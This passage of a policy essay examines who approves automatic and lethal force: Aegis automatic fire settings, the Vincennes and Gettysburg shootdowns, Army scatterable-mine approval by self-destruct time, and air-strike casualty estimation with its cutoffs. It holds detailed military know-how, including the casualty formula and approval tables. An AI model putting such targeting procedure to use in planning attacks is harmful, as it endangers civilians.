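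The Navy has also recommended that these orders include a table of weapon settings. The table has a column for each of three weapons postures, numbered three, two and one, and a fourth column called "tactical" for heightened readiness. Captains base the settings on the local threat, current intelligence, and their ship's capabilities and limitations. Once the captain has set the posture, a watch officer can look up how to configure the weapons without asking.

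This is a working table of modes by condition, the kind that the conditional rule for a learned recognizer would need. The conditions are mainly the danger to the ship and the state of its equipment. Completed tables aren't public, so outsiders can't tell which columns include auto-special, if any do.

A captain who fills in such a table should have a written account of the system's limits. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, the specification for the Navy's combat system manuals, requires the manuals to explain how crews can insert doctrine to adjust the system's automatic reactions to threats and surroundings. The manuals must also describe what the system can and cannot do against each group of air threats in clear and cluttered environments, and cover crew fatigue, failed equipment, and the system's limits in automatic and semi-automatic modes.

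These requirements are sensible, and a buyer of learned recognizers could copy most of them. But a manual can only list limits that someone has already found. The Navy's experience in 2016 suggests that it did not fully understand Aegis in the Red Sea, however carefully its manuals followed the specification.

### Command by negation

Navy commanders often use command by negation, letting subordinates act without asking and intervening only to overrule them. In a carrier strike group, the admiral delegates air defence, submarine hunting and other parts of the battle to separate commanders, who carry on unless the admiral objects.

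Captain P. J. Doerr's *CWC Revisited* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1986) defends this arrangement. Doerr argued that fast weapons left commanders only tens of minutes to decide, and that no single person could control a battle in detail across the whole Norwegian Sea. He rejected the complaint that such delegation stifles initiative, because the delegated commanders leave much of the execution to individual ships. Williams applies the same principle to ballistic missile defence, where a ship's opportunity to fire may last seconds.

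Auto-special is similar, but the computer takes the subordinate's place. In both cases, the action goes ahead unless someone objects. A short deadline is a reason to delegate, but it also weakens the supervision that is supposed to make delegation safe.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

The two best-known mistakes involving Aegis ships are evidence against the view that human control is the safe setting and that a crew should return to it whenever it doubts the automation.

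On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civilian and military traffic. In Scharre's account, an Iranian F-14 fighter took off at nearly the same time and then turned away, and the crew of the Vincennes confused the two tracks. The airliner kept to its usual route, which led towards the ship, and its transponder was transmitting normally. The crew sent warnings on military and civilian frequencies and received no answer. The captain believed that a fighter was about to attack and gave the order to fire. All 290 people on the airliner died.

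Scharre does not name the ship's setting, but the captain gave the order, so this was not an auto-special engagement. The captain, whom the Navy entrusts with automatic fire, made the wrong decision.

Scharre blames human error and thinks more automation might have helped. The crew had too much information to absorb during a gun battle, but the computer would have registered the airliner's transponder signal and route. He argues that a system running well-written doctrine should not have fired.

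This is plausible, but it depends on where the statement gets a track's identity. If the statement used the transponder signal directly, it would have excluded the airliner. If it used the crew's label, and the crew had labelled the track a hostile F-14, the computer would have made the same mistake faster.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Scharre wrote in 2018 that nothing like the Vincennes incident had happened in the nearly thirty years since. He gave much of the credit to the Navy's training of Aegis crews and their frequent use of the system, but added that this good record came mostly from peacetime.

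On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired interceptor missiles at two U.S. Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's strike group had just launched its first attack on the Houthis in Yemen, who responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile. Its two airmen ejected before the interceptor hit, and both survived. The second interceptor passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

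The ship's system for identifying friendly aircraft by their transponder replies had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know. The data link that shares aircraft positions between ships and jets had been down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its own helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had faults too. People on the Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown".

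The Gettysburg had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and it took no part in planning that day's attack. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of joint training among the causes, along with poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people did not challenge the mistake firmly enough.

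According to Breaking Defense (2025), investigators blamed the captain most heavily, but they also found that people throughout the chain of command had missed warning signs and relied too much on the ship's technology. They concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given the information he had, and "neither responsible nor prudent". The Washington Times (2025) quotes their finding that "multiple data points" should have shown the jets to be friendly. The captain left the ship in January 2025, but the heavily redacted report the Navy published does not show whether this was a punishment.

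### Which setting the ships were using

Press accounts of the investigation do not name the Aegis setting in use. The investigators referred to the captain's "decision to shoot", and the crew held fire on the third jet, so a person probably ordered each launch. That would fit the manual, Semi-Auto or Auto SM setting.

The Navy also appears not to have disclosed whether any of its ships used auto-special in the Red Sea, so outsiders have no combat record by which to judge the setting. More than 30 of its surface warships took part in the fighting, and a chart in the Gettysburg investigation shows over 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces by late 2024. Some of those attacks may have been the kind for which crews prepare saturation doctrine. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Aegis among weapons that can select and engage targets without a human under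 defined conditions, but this describes the system's capabilities rather than how crews have used it.

### Human control with the same faulty data

The Vincennes crew misjudged the aircraft even though its transponder signal was available, whereas the Gettysburg crew trusted a display that was wrong. Turning off automatic fire would not have helped on the Gettysburg, because the person who takes over from the computer sees the same "unknown" on the screen. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre's 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, gives a similar account of the Tornado's loss in 2003. He describes the Patriot battery as semi-automatic, with an operator who accepted the software's mistaken identification, although Hawley implies that the battery was in automatic mode.

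A person can use information that no doctrine statement covers. For example, someone on the Gettysburg could have asked the carrier whether any jets were still in the air. But a statement applies all its criteria every time, even when the crew is tired or under attack. A statement with a minimum speed might have excluded the F/A-18s, because a jet slowing to land usually flies more slowly than a cruise missile. We can't tell which kind of control would have been safer here without knowing what the statement would have contained.

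In the same 2016 report, Scharre also argues for human control because people fail in different ways. Two officers in the same situation may decide differently, while every copy of an automated weapon can make the same error at once. He is right about the copies, but crews who rely on the same equipment can also err together. After the Gettysburg incident, the Navy found that a fault involving the identification system affected ships across the fleet. TWZ quotes an officer who put the cost of correcting Aegis's deficiencies at over $55 million so far.

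Command by negation also failed that night. The Gettysburg was responsible for the strike group's air defence and might have corrected another cruiser's mistake, but this time the mistake was its own. A military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile, and then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about one minute, so a very quick order might have saved the second jet but was very unlikely to have saved the first.

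Battle orders might have offered better protection. For instance, they could have forbidden the crew to fire at an unknown track near the carrier while the identification system was faulty, unless the carrier confirmed that no jets were there. But the watch didn't know about the fault, so they wouldn't have known to apply such a rule. Published accounts don't describe the Gettysburg's actual orders.

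Their superiors did not have a full picture either. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded U.S. naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the group's equipment and its lack of proficiency. Information about the equipment failures had not been properly passed up the chain of command. An admiral asked to approve the Gettysburg's weapon settings that night might not have known that the ship could not reliably recognize friendly jets.

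## Scatterable mines: approval level set by how long the mine stays live

The U.S. Army sets the approval level for scatterable mines by how long the mines should stay live before they destroy themselves. Every echelon can know that duration equally well, whereas neither the captain of the Gettysburg nor his superiors knew the true state of the ship's equipment that night.

Artillery, aircraft or vehicles spread scatterable mines over the surface of the ground. A mine is a very simple automatic weapon. Once armed, it explodes when a target sets it off, without anyone ordering the explosion. Whoever approves a minefield therefore approves every later explosion in it, much as an officer who switches on automatic mode approves the shots that follow.

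The rule appears in an Army manual, Field Manual 20-32, *Mine/Countermine Operations*. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, quotes the manual's description of the timer. Each mine must receive two signals at launch, usually a physical one such as spin and an electronic one. The electronic signal starts the self-destruct clock. After a delay that lets the mine come to rest, its circuits run a self-test. About 0.5% of mines fail the test and self-destruct immediately. The rest stay live until a target sets them off or they self-destruct at 80 to 100% of the set time. Most systems can be set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. If the self-destruct mechanism fails, the battery should run down within 120 days and leave the mine unable to fire.

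### Who may approve which field

GAO used the 29 May 1998 edition of the manual, which includes changes up to 22 August 2001. In that edition, authority over scatterable minefields starts with the corps commander. A corps contains several divisions, a division several brigades, and a brigade several battalions. How far down the commander may delegate the authority depends on the mines' timer and on what delivers them.

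| Delivery | Time to self-destruction | Lowest level that may approve |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery or ground vehicle | 24 hours or less | Battalion, if corps, division and brigade have each delegated |
| Artillery or ground vehicle | More than 24 hours | Brigade, if corps and division have each delegated |
| Helicopter | Any | Normally the commander who has command of the helicopter |
| Aeroplane (the Gator system) | Any | Normally corps, army or theatre, whichever assigns the aircraft's missions |
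| Portable dispenser, only to protect a unit's own position | Not a factor | Usually the company, team or base commander |

A brigade commander may delegate authority for a short-lived minefield to a battalion, which may not delegate it further. The brigade commander may not delegate authority for a long-lived minefield at all. Any commander in the chain may withhold the authority, so the table gives the lowest level permitted, and in a particular war a higher level may hold it.

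The timer setting determines the approval level only for mines laid by artillery and ground vehicles. For mines dropped by aircraft, authority depends on who controls the aircraft, so a Gator field set for 4 hours needs the same approval as one set for 15 days. The Army has since replaced the manual, so a corps today may use different wording or a different threshold.

### One battalion, two requests

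Suppose a battalion expects an attack through a valley on its flank, and its superiors have delegated approval as far as the table allows. The battalion commander wants artillery to close the valley with mines for the morning and chooses the 4-hour setting. Because that is below 24 hours, the commander may approve the field. The guns fire at 06:00. The mines should start destroying themselves at 09:12, 80% of the way through the 4 hours, and none should remain at 10:00.

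If the commander wants the valley closed until the day after tomorrow, the mines need the 48-hour setting. Mines fired at 06:00 on Monday should begin destroying themselves at 20:24 on Tuesday and be gone by 06:00 on Wednesday. The ground, the guns and the enemy are the same, but the request must now go to the brigade commander, or to the division if it has kept the authority over long-lived fields.

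The manual's 24-hour threshold is easy to apply partly because none of the usual duration settings is close to it.

Asking the brigade also makes sense when the mines will stay live longer. A battalion commander can predict fairly reliably where the battalion will be for the next 4 hours, but over two days the brigade may want to send another battalion through the valley, and the mines would block it. The manual warned that modern manoeuvre warfare puts forces changing position at greater risk from their own side's minefields.

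Approval may come in two steps. According to Army Study Guide's *Scatterable Minefield Request*, an unofficial reference for soldiers, a unit first asks permission to plan a minefield. It must then get authority to release the mines, normally by sending a warning 30 minutes beforehand for the higher commander to acknowledge and approve. The brigade commander in the example could therefore approve a 48-hour minefield on Sunday and still refuse to release the mines at 05:30 on Monday if friendly troops had moved into the valley.

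### Why officers can follow the rule

How long a scatterable mine stays live is a property of the munition, chosen before launch. The Army's artillery mines come with either short-duration or long-duration fuzes, so the gun crew, the battalion and the brigade can all check which type is being used. They can tell whether the minefield's duration is above or below the 24-hour threshold without observing the site, and nothing that happens there after launch can change that. The portable dispenser is an exception because its operator can restart the 4-hour timer by remote control.

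Weather and civilian traffic are much harder to use as conditions. If the brigade had instead allowed mines "while no civilians are using the valley road", the battalion would have needed someone to watch the road and a way to disarm the mines when a tractor appeared. Ordinary scatterable mines can't be controlled this way. The same difficulty arises when a learned recognizer's surroundings change after a commander has approved its use.

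A mine with an hour left on its timer will still explode under the wrong vehicle, such as a tractor. The rule limits how long such accidents can happen and requires a more senior officer to approve mines that stay live longer. It uses duration as a proxy for several dangers that the Army can't measure in advance, including the presence of civilians or friendly troops and changes of plan.

A battalion could get around the limit by firing a new 4-hour field each time the last one expired. Twelve fields in a row would close the valley for 48 hours without the brigade's approval. But the battalion would have to decide again each time, with fresh information about who was in the valley, and would use far more ammunition.

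### Mines that outlast the timer

The rule assumes that a mine set for 4 hours is no longer live after that. The Pentagon told GAO that self-destruction worked 99.99% of the time and that the battery backup was even more reliable. It based these claims on proving-ground tests of nearly 67,000 mines over 14 years, which left no live mines. Other evidence that GAO collected suggests much higher failure rates.

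| Evidence | Reported failures |
|---|---|
| Pentagon's stated rate for self-destruction | 0.01% |
| Field Manual 20-32, for American scatterable mines generally | 2 to 5% fail to self-destruct as intended |
| Clearance of one sector of Kuwait after the 1991 Gulf War | 1,977 unexploded mines, or about 1.7% of all those used in the war |
| Army study of July 2000, for an antitank mine fired by artillery | Over 7% with short-duration fuzes, over 10% with long-duration fuzes |
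| Test of the Volcano system, which dispenses mines from a vehicle or helicopter | 66 of 564 mines, or about 12% |

These percentages measure different things. A mine that never armed is a failure but may be harmless, and one that explodes early doesn't endanger anyone who has stayed out of the field. The 66 Volcano failures included 24 mines that had not armed, 6 that detonated early, 1 that detonated late and 1 dud that could still explode. To judge whether the valley is safe at 10:00, a commander needs the rate of live mines, which is lower than the overall failure rate.

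The Kuwaiti figures are the most troubling because they come from a real battlefield. American forces reported using about 118,000 scatterable mines in the war. At the Pentagon's rate, about 12 of these should have failed to self-destruct. The contractor CMS reported finding 1,977 in its sector, one of seven in Kuwait. Former CMS employees said they had treated the mines as hazardous and that the mines had not self-destructed as designed. Some also believed they had seen Gator mines explode more than a year after the war, which should have been impossible if the batteries had run down.

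The Pentagon objected that CMS might have misidentified some of the ordnance. The objection was reasonable for at least one type, since CMS reported 746 antitank mines of a model that the Pentagon said it had not fired. But excluding all 746 still leaves 1,231, about a hundred times the expected number. The Pentagon's own mine programme manager had visited the clearance operation and judged its records thorough and accurate. Pentagon experts suggested that troops might have misused some mines, or that American forces had used many thousands more than they reported. Either explanation could lower the failure rate, but the mines would have been just as dangerous to anyone crossing that ground.

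One system, the portable dispenser, may have been far worse. Human Rights Watch, citing court documents, reports that 40% of the antipersonnel mines made for it were hazardous duds. The manufacturer's production ended in 1993 amid lawsuits and allegations of fraud, so this figure is poor evidence about scatterable mines in general. But it shows that faulty manufacturing can make a stated 4-hour life badly misleading.

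According to the field manuals that GAO reviewed, self-destructing mines also become less reliable on sand, snow, hillsides, vegetation and hard surfaces. Between 5 and 15% come to rest on their edges. The timer setting is the same in all these places, but it may be a less reliable guide to when a mine will self-destruct. The proving-ground tests therefore seem to have validated the mines' reliability only for a limited range of conditions, and the approval table doesn't account for whether a battalion is fighting in those conditions.

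The Army also planned for the timer to fail. Under its manual, troops were to treat any mine they found after the set time as unexploded ordnance. Commanders could remove a field's markings once the time had passed, but had to keep a record of its location in case some mines remained. Bomb disposal specialists waited 22 days before approaching Gator duds, which is the longest timer setting, 15 days, plus a safety margin of about half that.

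These precautions depended on troops knowing where the mines were. In the Gulf War, according to an Army report, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and ground units manoeuvred through minefields they did not know about. Another military document described the locations and self-destruct times as "next to impossible to obtain". American records attribute no American casualties to American mines, but they list the cause of many casualties as unknown.

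### Who must authorize mines now

American policy on antipersonnel mines has changed with successive presidents. In 2020 the White House cancelled an Obama administration policy that barred American forces from using them outside the Korean Peninsula. The Biden administration restored that limit in 2022. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed it again on 2 December 2025, in a memo issued with an interim policy for all landmines (Department of War, 2025).

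Under the interim policy, a combatant commander must approve the use of mines. Combatant commanders are the most senior American field commanders, and each is usually responsible for all forces in a large region such as Europe or the Pacific. They may authorize mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances" without the Secretary's prior permission, but must then promptly report the decision to the Secretary through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

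The policy has no geographic limits. It prohibits mines that lack either a self-destruct mechanism or a backup that deactivates them, except for a small stock for training in mine clearance. Every mine must destroy itself within 30 days. The mines described here are usually set to self-destruct well before then, so the limit does little to restrict them.

The Army's delegation rules would apply only after the combatant commander had authorized mines for the campaign, so the battalion in the example would need that authorization even for its 4-hour field. The policy doesn't specify whether a combatant commander may delegate this decision, and it leaves further limits to the rules of engagement. Senior commanders therefore control whether a force uses mines at all, while a much more junior officer may decide on a particular field.

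A battalion can read on a label whether a mine stays live for 4 hours or 48, but "exceptional circumstances" has no set measure, and the combatant commander judges whether they exist.

Hegseth asked for a recommended permanent policy within 90 days, or by early March 2026. The interim policy remains in force until he signs a replacement, and none appears to have been published. In June 2026 FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group in Washington, still described the December memo as current policy.

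The interim policy's humanitarian argument, that mines which reliably destroy and deactivate themselves pose no long-term hazard, depends heavily on the timer. In 2020 officials put the chance of an antipersonnel mine staying active beyond its set time at 6 in a million, according to The Washington Times (2020). At that rate, the 118,000 mines of the Gulf War would have left fewer than one live mine on average. The interim policy requires the services to keep checking the reliability of stored mines and to comply with an international protocol on mines, but it gives no failure rate of its own.

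Amnesty International opposes the change and calls the mines indiscriminate. Better timers would not resolve that objection, because a mine can't distinguish a soldier from a farmer while it is live.

The policy also encourages the services to evaluate weapons that a crew could switch on for an imminent threat and off afterwards. Army units had asked for mines like this after the Gulf War. With such mines, a commander could withdraw permission while a field was still live, but someone would have to be watching the valley to know when.

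## Air strikes: approval level set by expected civilian deaths

American forces have also used the expected number of civilian deaths to decide who must approve an air strike. Analysts have to forecast this number, whereas a battalion can check how long its mines will stay live by looking at the fuze.

The Pentagon calls this forecast a collateral damage estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) explains the procedure in detail. A Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus from August 2026 cites a replacement edition dated 31 July 2024, so some details may have changed.

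### Five levels of analysis

Analysts first confirm that someone has positively identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. They then draw a hazard area around the target, using a radius from tables based on weapons tests, combat observations and computer models. If the area contains no civilians or civilian buildings, the result is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise the result is "high", and they move to the next level, which assumes a more specific weapon or tighter limits on its use.

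| Level | What the analysts consider | What a "low" result permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the American inventory | Any of those weapons |
| 2 | Guided weapons in general | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | That warhead, or a guided one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | The same warhead, usually set to explode inside the target or underground, with civilians assumed to be indoors | That warhead with those restrictions |
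| 5 | The number of likely civilian casualties | An attack within the limit set for the operation |

Civilians can still be at risk when the result is "low". At the first three levels, the radius is the distance beyond which a person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. Level 4 instead uses a 1% limit on blast damage to nearby buildings. Some targets, including buildings with both military and civilian uses, need a level 5 analysis regardless of the earlier results.

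Each level also adds restrictions that can make the attack harder to carry out. For example, a bomb that must explode underground may not destroy the target, and a required direction of approach may take the aircraft over enemy defences.

### The casualty estimate

At level 5, analysts make a calculation for each affected building or outdoor area:

*expected casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor*

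The affected area is the part of the total floor area within the weapon's radius. Analysts take the number of people from a regional table with separate day and night figures for homes, schools, offices and other places. They also allow for occasional events such as religious holidays, and can replace the table's figures with recent intelligence.

The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. For a guided bomb that explodes inside its target, the factor for a neighbouring building is 1 if any part of that building lies within the inner half of the bomb's radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches it. Analysts add up the results, include any known human shields who remain at risk, and round up to a whole number.

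They compare this total with the noncombatant cutoff value, a limit in the operation's rules of engagement. The 2015 instruction uses the word "casualties", which can include the wounded, but officials and critics usually discuss the cutoff as a number of deaths. The President or the Secretary of Defense normally sets the cutoff, but a combatant commander may set it if neither has.

If the estimate of civilian deaths is above the cutoff by day but not by night, the strike still counts as "low", with the restriction "Night attack only". If the estimate is above the cutoff at all times, the strike needs approval from the Secretary or the President, unless they have delegated that power. Subordinates have standing permission for strikes up to the cutoff.

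### One target, three ways to attack it

Suppose an armed group's command post stands near an office building and a block of flats, and the cutoff is 10 expected civilian deaths. The large bomb's radius covers 3,000 square feet of the offices, some of it within the inner half of the radius, and 2,000 square feet of the flats, all within the outer half. The offices hold 6 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 0.5 by night, and the flats hold 2 by day and 8 by night. These figures are invented, but the calculation follows the 2015 formula.

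| Plan | Offices | Flats | Total, rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb by day | 3 × 6 × 1 = 18 | 2 × 2 × 0.25 = 1 | 19 |
| Large bomb by night | 3 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 2 × 8 × 0.25 = 4 | 6 |
| Smaller bomb by day | 1.5 × 6 × 0.25 = 2.25 | Outside the radius | 3 |

The first plan has to go to the Secretary of Defense. Either waiting for night or using the smaller bomb brings the strike under the cutoff, so a commander in the field may approve it. Either change should also save lives, because fewer people would be nearby at night and a smaller explosion would reach fewer people.

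The planners could also keep the large bomb and the daytime attack, but aim a few metres farther from the offices. Suppose the outer half of the bomb's blast radius still covers 3,000 square feet of the building, but the inner half no longer reaches it. The casualty factor falls to 0.25, and the estimated total drops from 19 to 6. The real danger would also fall, but probably by less than two-thirds, because blast weakens gradually with distance while the casualty factor drops in a single step.

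### The cutoff from 2001 to 2018

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, traces the cutoff to 7 October 2001, when he ran the operations cell for the Predator drone. He told Defense Daily, a trade publication, that a drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer in Florida stopped the strike because four unidentified people were close to him. Gersten says they were bodyguards. A few months later, U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, held a conference to agree on cutoffs in advance. With a cutoff of six, a commander could have struck a target near four bystanders without arguing with a lawyer.

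According to Gersten, commanders wanted the cutoff because it would let them strike. His dislike of lawyers' influence over these decisions may colour his account, but the purpose he describes fits how a standing permission works.

For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the best-supported threshold is 30 expected civilian deaths. Human Rights Watch wrote that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to approve any target with an estimate above 30. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the war, says in Business Insider's *the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up to 29 civilians* that 29 expected deaths were "not a problem" for a strike on Saddam Hussein, but 30 required approval from Rumsfeld or President Bush. Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009), an opinion piece, gives the threshold as 50. It also mentions more than 50 approved strikes, so someone may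 have confused the two numbers.

The procedure gave planners ways to reduce harm. Human Rights Watch (2003) found that they typically attacked when they expected the fewest civilians to be present, and that they also chose the angle of attack to limit harm. Chris Woods, the director of the monitoring group Airwars, told Defense Daily that civilians fare better under a low cutoff. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a cutoff of zero backfires because it prolongs the war and gives groups like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. The Defense Daily report gives no figures for either claim.

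The cutoff also gave planners a reason to favour estimates just below it. A planner could avoid having to ask Rumsfeld by lowering an estimate from 31 to 29, either by changing the bomb or by choosing a more favourable assumption. The 2015 instruction sometimes lets analysts use either the nearest building or the weakest one, and assuming a stronger building can lower the estimate. The instruction requires analysts to be consistent and to tell the commander what they assumed. The published accounts do not show that planners manipulated estimates, but a commander could not tell from an estimate of 29 alone how planners had reached it.

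Senior approval seems to have stopped very few strikes. According to Andrew Cockburn's book *Kill Chain*, which Business Insider quotes, the Air Force general Michael Moseley reported after the 2003 invasion that commanders had asked at least fifty times for clearance to risk thirty or more civilian lives, and their superiors had never refused. Gersten, a deputy commander in the later campaign against Islamic State, describes the same pattern. He would wake General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for a cutoff of 15, and "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best.

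This gives little reason to think that the senior commanders exercised independent judgement about the strikes that reached them. The rule may still have had an effect if planners changed or abandoned their worst plans to avoid asking for approval.

During much of the Obama administration, the cutoff for most targets was zero, although Gersten says the most valuable targets had higher cutoffs. Under the 2015 formula, analysts round up, so even an estimate of 0.1 casualties becomes 1 and exceeds a zero cutoff.

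The Pentagon dropped the cutoff from its estimation procedure in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not been "either effective or useful". Commanders can still withhold authority in other ways. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that rules of engagement usually include procedures for commanders at every level to request more authority.

### Mosul and Raqqa after authority moved

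Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon relaxed the rules of engagement against Islamic State at the end of 2016, but doesn't give the text of the order. In practice, subordinates already had some authority to approve strikes. Gersten says that in 2015 and 2016 Austin and Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who led the campaign, trusted them to order strikes they judged proportionate. By March 2017, Brigadier General John Richardson, at a base in Erbil, could approve strikes in Mosul.

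On 17 March he approved an air strike against two snipers on the second floor of a building in the city's al-Jadidah district. The bomb killed the snipers and set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there. More than 100 civilians in the building died.

According to Central Command releases obtained by Defense Daily, Richardson did not know that civilians were in the building. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of it for two days, and earlier observation had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside. Iraqi troops were within 65 metres of the snipers, so planners did not make even an informal casualty estimate just before the strike. The investigating officer concluded that Richardson would not have approved the attack if he had known how many people were inside. John Emery, a scholar who has written about casualty estimates, calls the strike negligent because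 the planners assumed away an obvious risk.

A more senior commander would probably have made the same decision with the same information. Even under the old cutoff of zero, the strike might not have gone to a senior commander, because planners who believed the building was empty would have estimated no casualties. A formal estimate could also have missed the explosives, since the 2015 procedure excludes secondary explosions. A senior commander with more time might have insisted on waiting for the weather to clear, but the snipers were already endangering the Iraqi troops.

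Later that year, American and allied forces fought Islamic State for the Syrian city of Raqqa. RAND, a research organization, studied the battle at the Pentagon's request and interviewed more than 80 people. The Pentagon counted 178 civilians killed. According to Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently's *Civilian Casualties*, outside groups identified 744 deaths that they attributed to American strikes. They also had reports of hundreds more.

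RAND attributes the harm to several factors besides who approved the strikes. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and allies didn’t do enough to lessen civilian casualties*, RAND found that encircling the city "likely increased civilian harm". The coalition had few troops of its own on the ground and relied on air power, which reduced the risk to its soldiers but increased it for civilians. Islamic State fighters had dug in and deliberately targeted residents, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022). RAND also found that the coalition paid close attention to the risk of civilian casualties in each strike but largely ignored the longer-term effect on livelihoods.

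Woods puts more weight on weak controls and cites parts of Mosul where harm quickly became catastrophic. He may be right that delegation made things worse, but casualty totals can't settle the question because the fighting moved into crowded cities around the same time as the rules changed. Deaths could have risen even if senior commanders had kept all their authority.

The figures for the whole campaign don't show whether the change affected civilian deaths either. Airwars' *2019 Interim Better Practice Recommendations for DoD* (2019) counts more than 2,750 alleged incidents of civilian harm in Iraq and Syria, with local claims of up to 28,000 deaths, but these totals combine the years before and after the change. A fair test would compare strikes approved at different levels in similar neighbourhoods, with the same people counting the deaths.

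### Whether the estimates were accurate

A 2018 study, *Civilian Casualties: We Need Better Estimates—Not Just Better Numbers*, found that the military had never calibrated its formal estimates against actual results. Larry Lewis, one of its authors, had also worked on a 2010 study for the Joint Staff that called for the same check. He told Defense Daily that strikes on buildings systematically caused casualties that planners had not expected. He also referred to differences between predicted and actual harm, but did not give their size in the published interviews.

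Garlasco, who later investigated air strikes for the United Nations, says the military never compares predicted with actual deaths, in part because it stopped ground investigations in Afghanistan in 2015. He also says planners in 2003 used old census figures to estimate Iraq's population. A Pentagon spokesman replied that so many factors affect casualties that it was generally impractical to measure how well one estimation tool reduces them, but Lewis strongly disagrees.

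The spokesman is right that an enemy's behaviour can raise the death toll however good the tool is. Checking whether strikes with an estimate of 5 kill about five people is simpler than working out causes, but it requires a reliable count afterwards, which was hard to get in Raqqa. The outside groups' count there was more than four times the Pentagon's, so the same estimates could look accurate against one count and far too low against the other.

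The Joint Chiefs of Staff used cautious assumptions for the parts of the estimate they could calculate. For example, the density table starts from maximum occupancy, and many of the weapon radii assume the least accurate guidance system. But the procedure leaves out passersby and assumes the weapon works properly. It also assumes soft soil and rolling terrain, although the Joint Chiefs warn that a weapon's effects can reach much farther over flat, open ground. Estimates can therefore be too high for some strikes and much too low for others.

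The most serious error, misidentifying the target, can occur before the calculation begins. According to the 2015 instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from this error. Analysts must confirm that someone has identified the target, but they are not responsible for identifying it themselves. If a family's house has been mistaken for a command post, even a careful estimate will count the neighbours but omit the family.

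These errors also affect a senior commander's decision to approve a strike, and the cutoff makes the problem worse. If analysts overestimate the deaths, the strike goes up the chain of command, where someone may notice the mistake, but if they underestimate them, it stays with the junior commander. Senior officers may therefore be least likely to review the strikes that most need it. A rule that referred a learned recognizer's targets to a senior officer only when the software's confidence score was low would have the same weakness, because wrong identifications can also score high.

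### The changes of 2025

In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to approve air strikes and special operations raids outside conventional battlefields. It also widened the range of people they could target, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes* reports that some high-profile strikes under President Biden needed approval from senior White House and Pentagon officials. Hegseth confirmed the change on 28 February.

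An official quoted in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) said high-ranking officers could now strike without White House approval if the target already had an official terrorist designation. Military leaders had complained that the old process was too slow for targets that might soon move.

A terrorist designation is easier to check than a casualty estimate because a commander can look it up. But it doesn't show who is standing near the target, or whether the person on the screen is the person designated.

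These reports describe who may approve a strike and don't mention a new numerical limit on civilian deaths. By March 2026 the Pentagon had also cut back some of its safeguards. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) criticizes Hegseth for removing senior military lawyers and abolishing "civilian environment teams" and other bodies meant to limit civilian harm. If those teams helped planners locate civilians, commanders now know less about whom they might kill, even though they have more authority to strike.

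## United States policy: which officials approve what

In the United States, the Pentagon usually decides whether a weapon will have an automatic mode long before a commander could switch it on in battle. It does so under its directive on autonomy in weapons. The latest public version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a directive from 2012.

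The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. Patriot's automatic mode and the Aegis auto-special setting therefore appear to meet the definition, although the directive names neither system.

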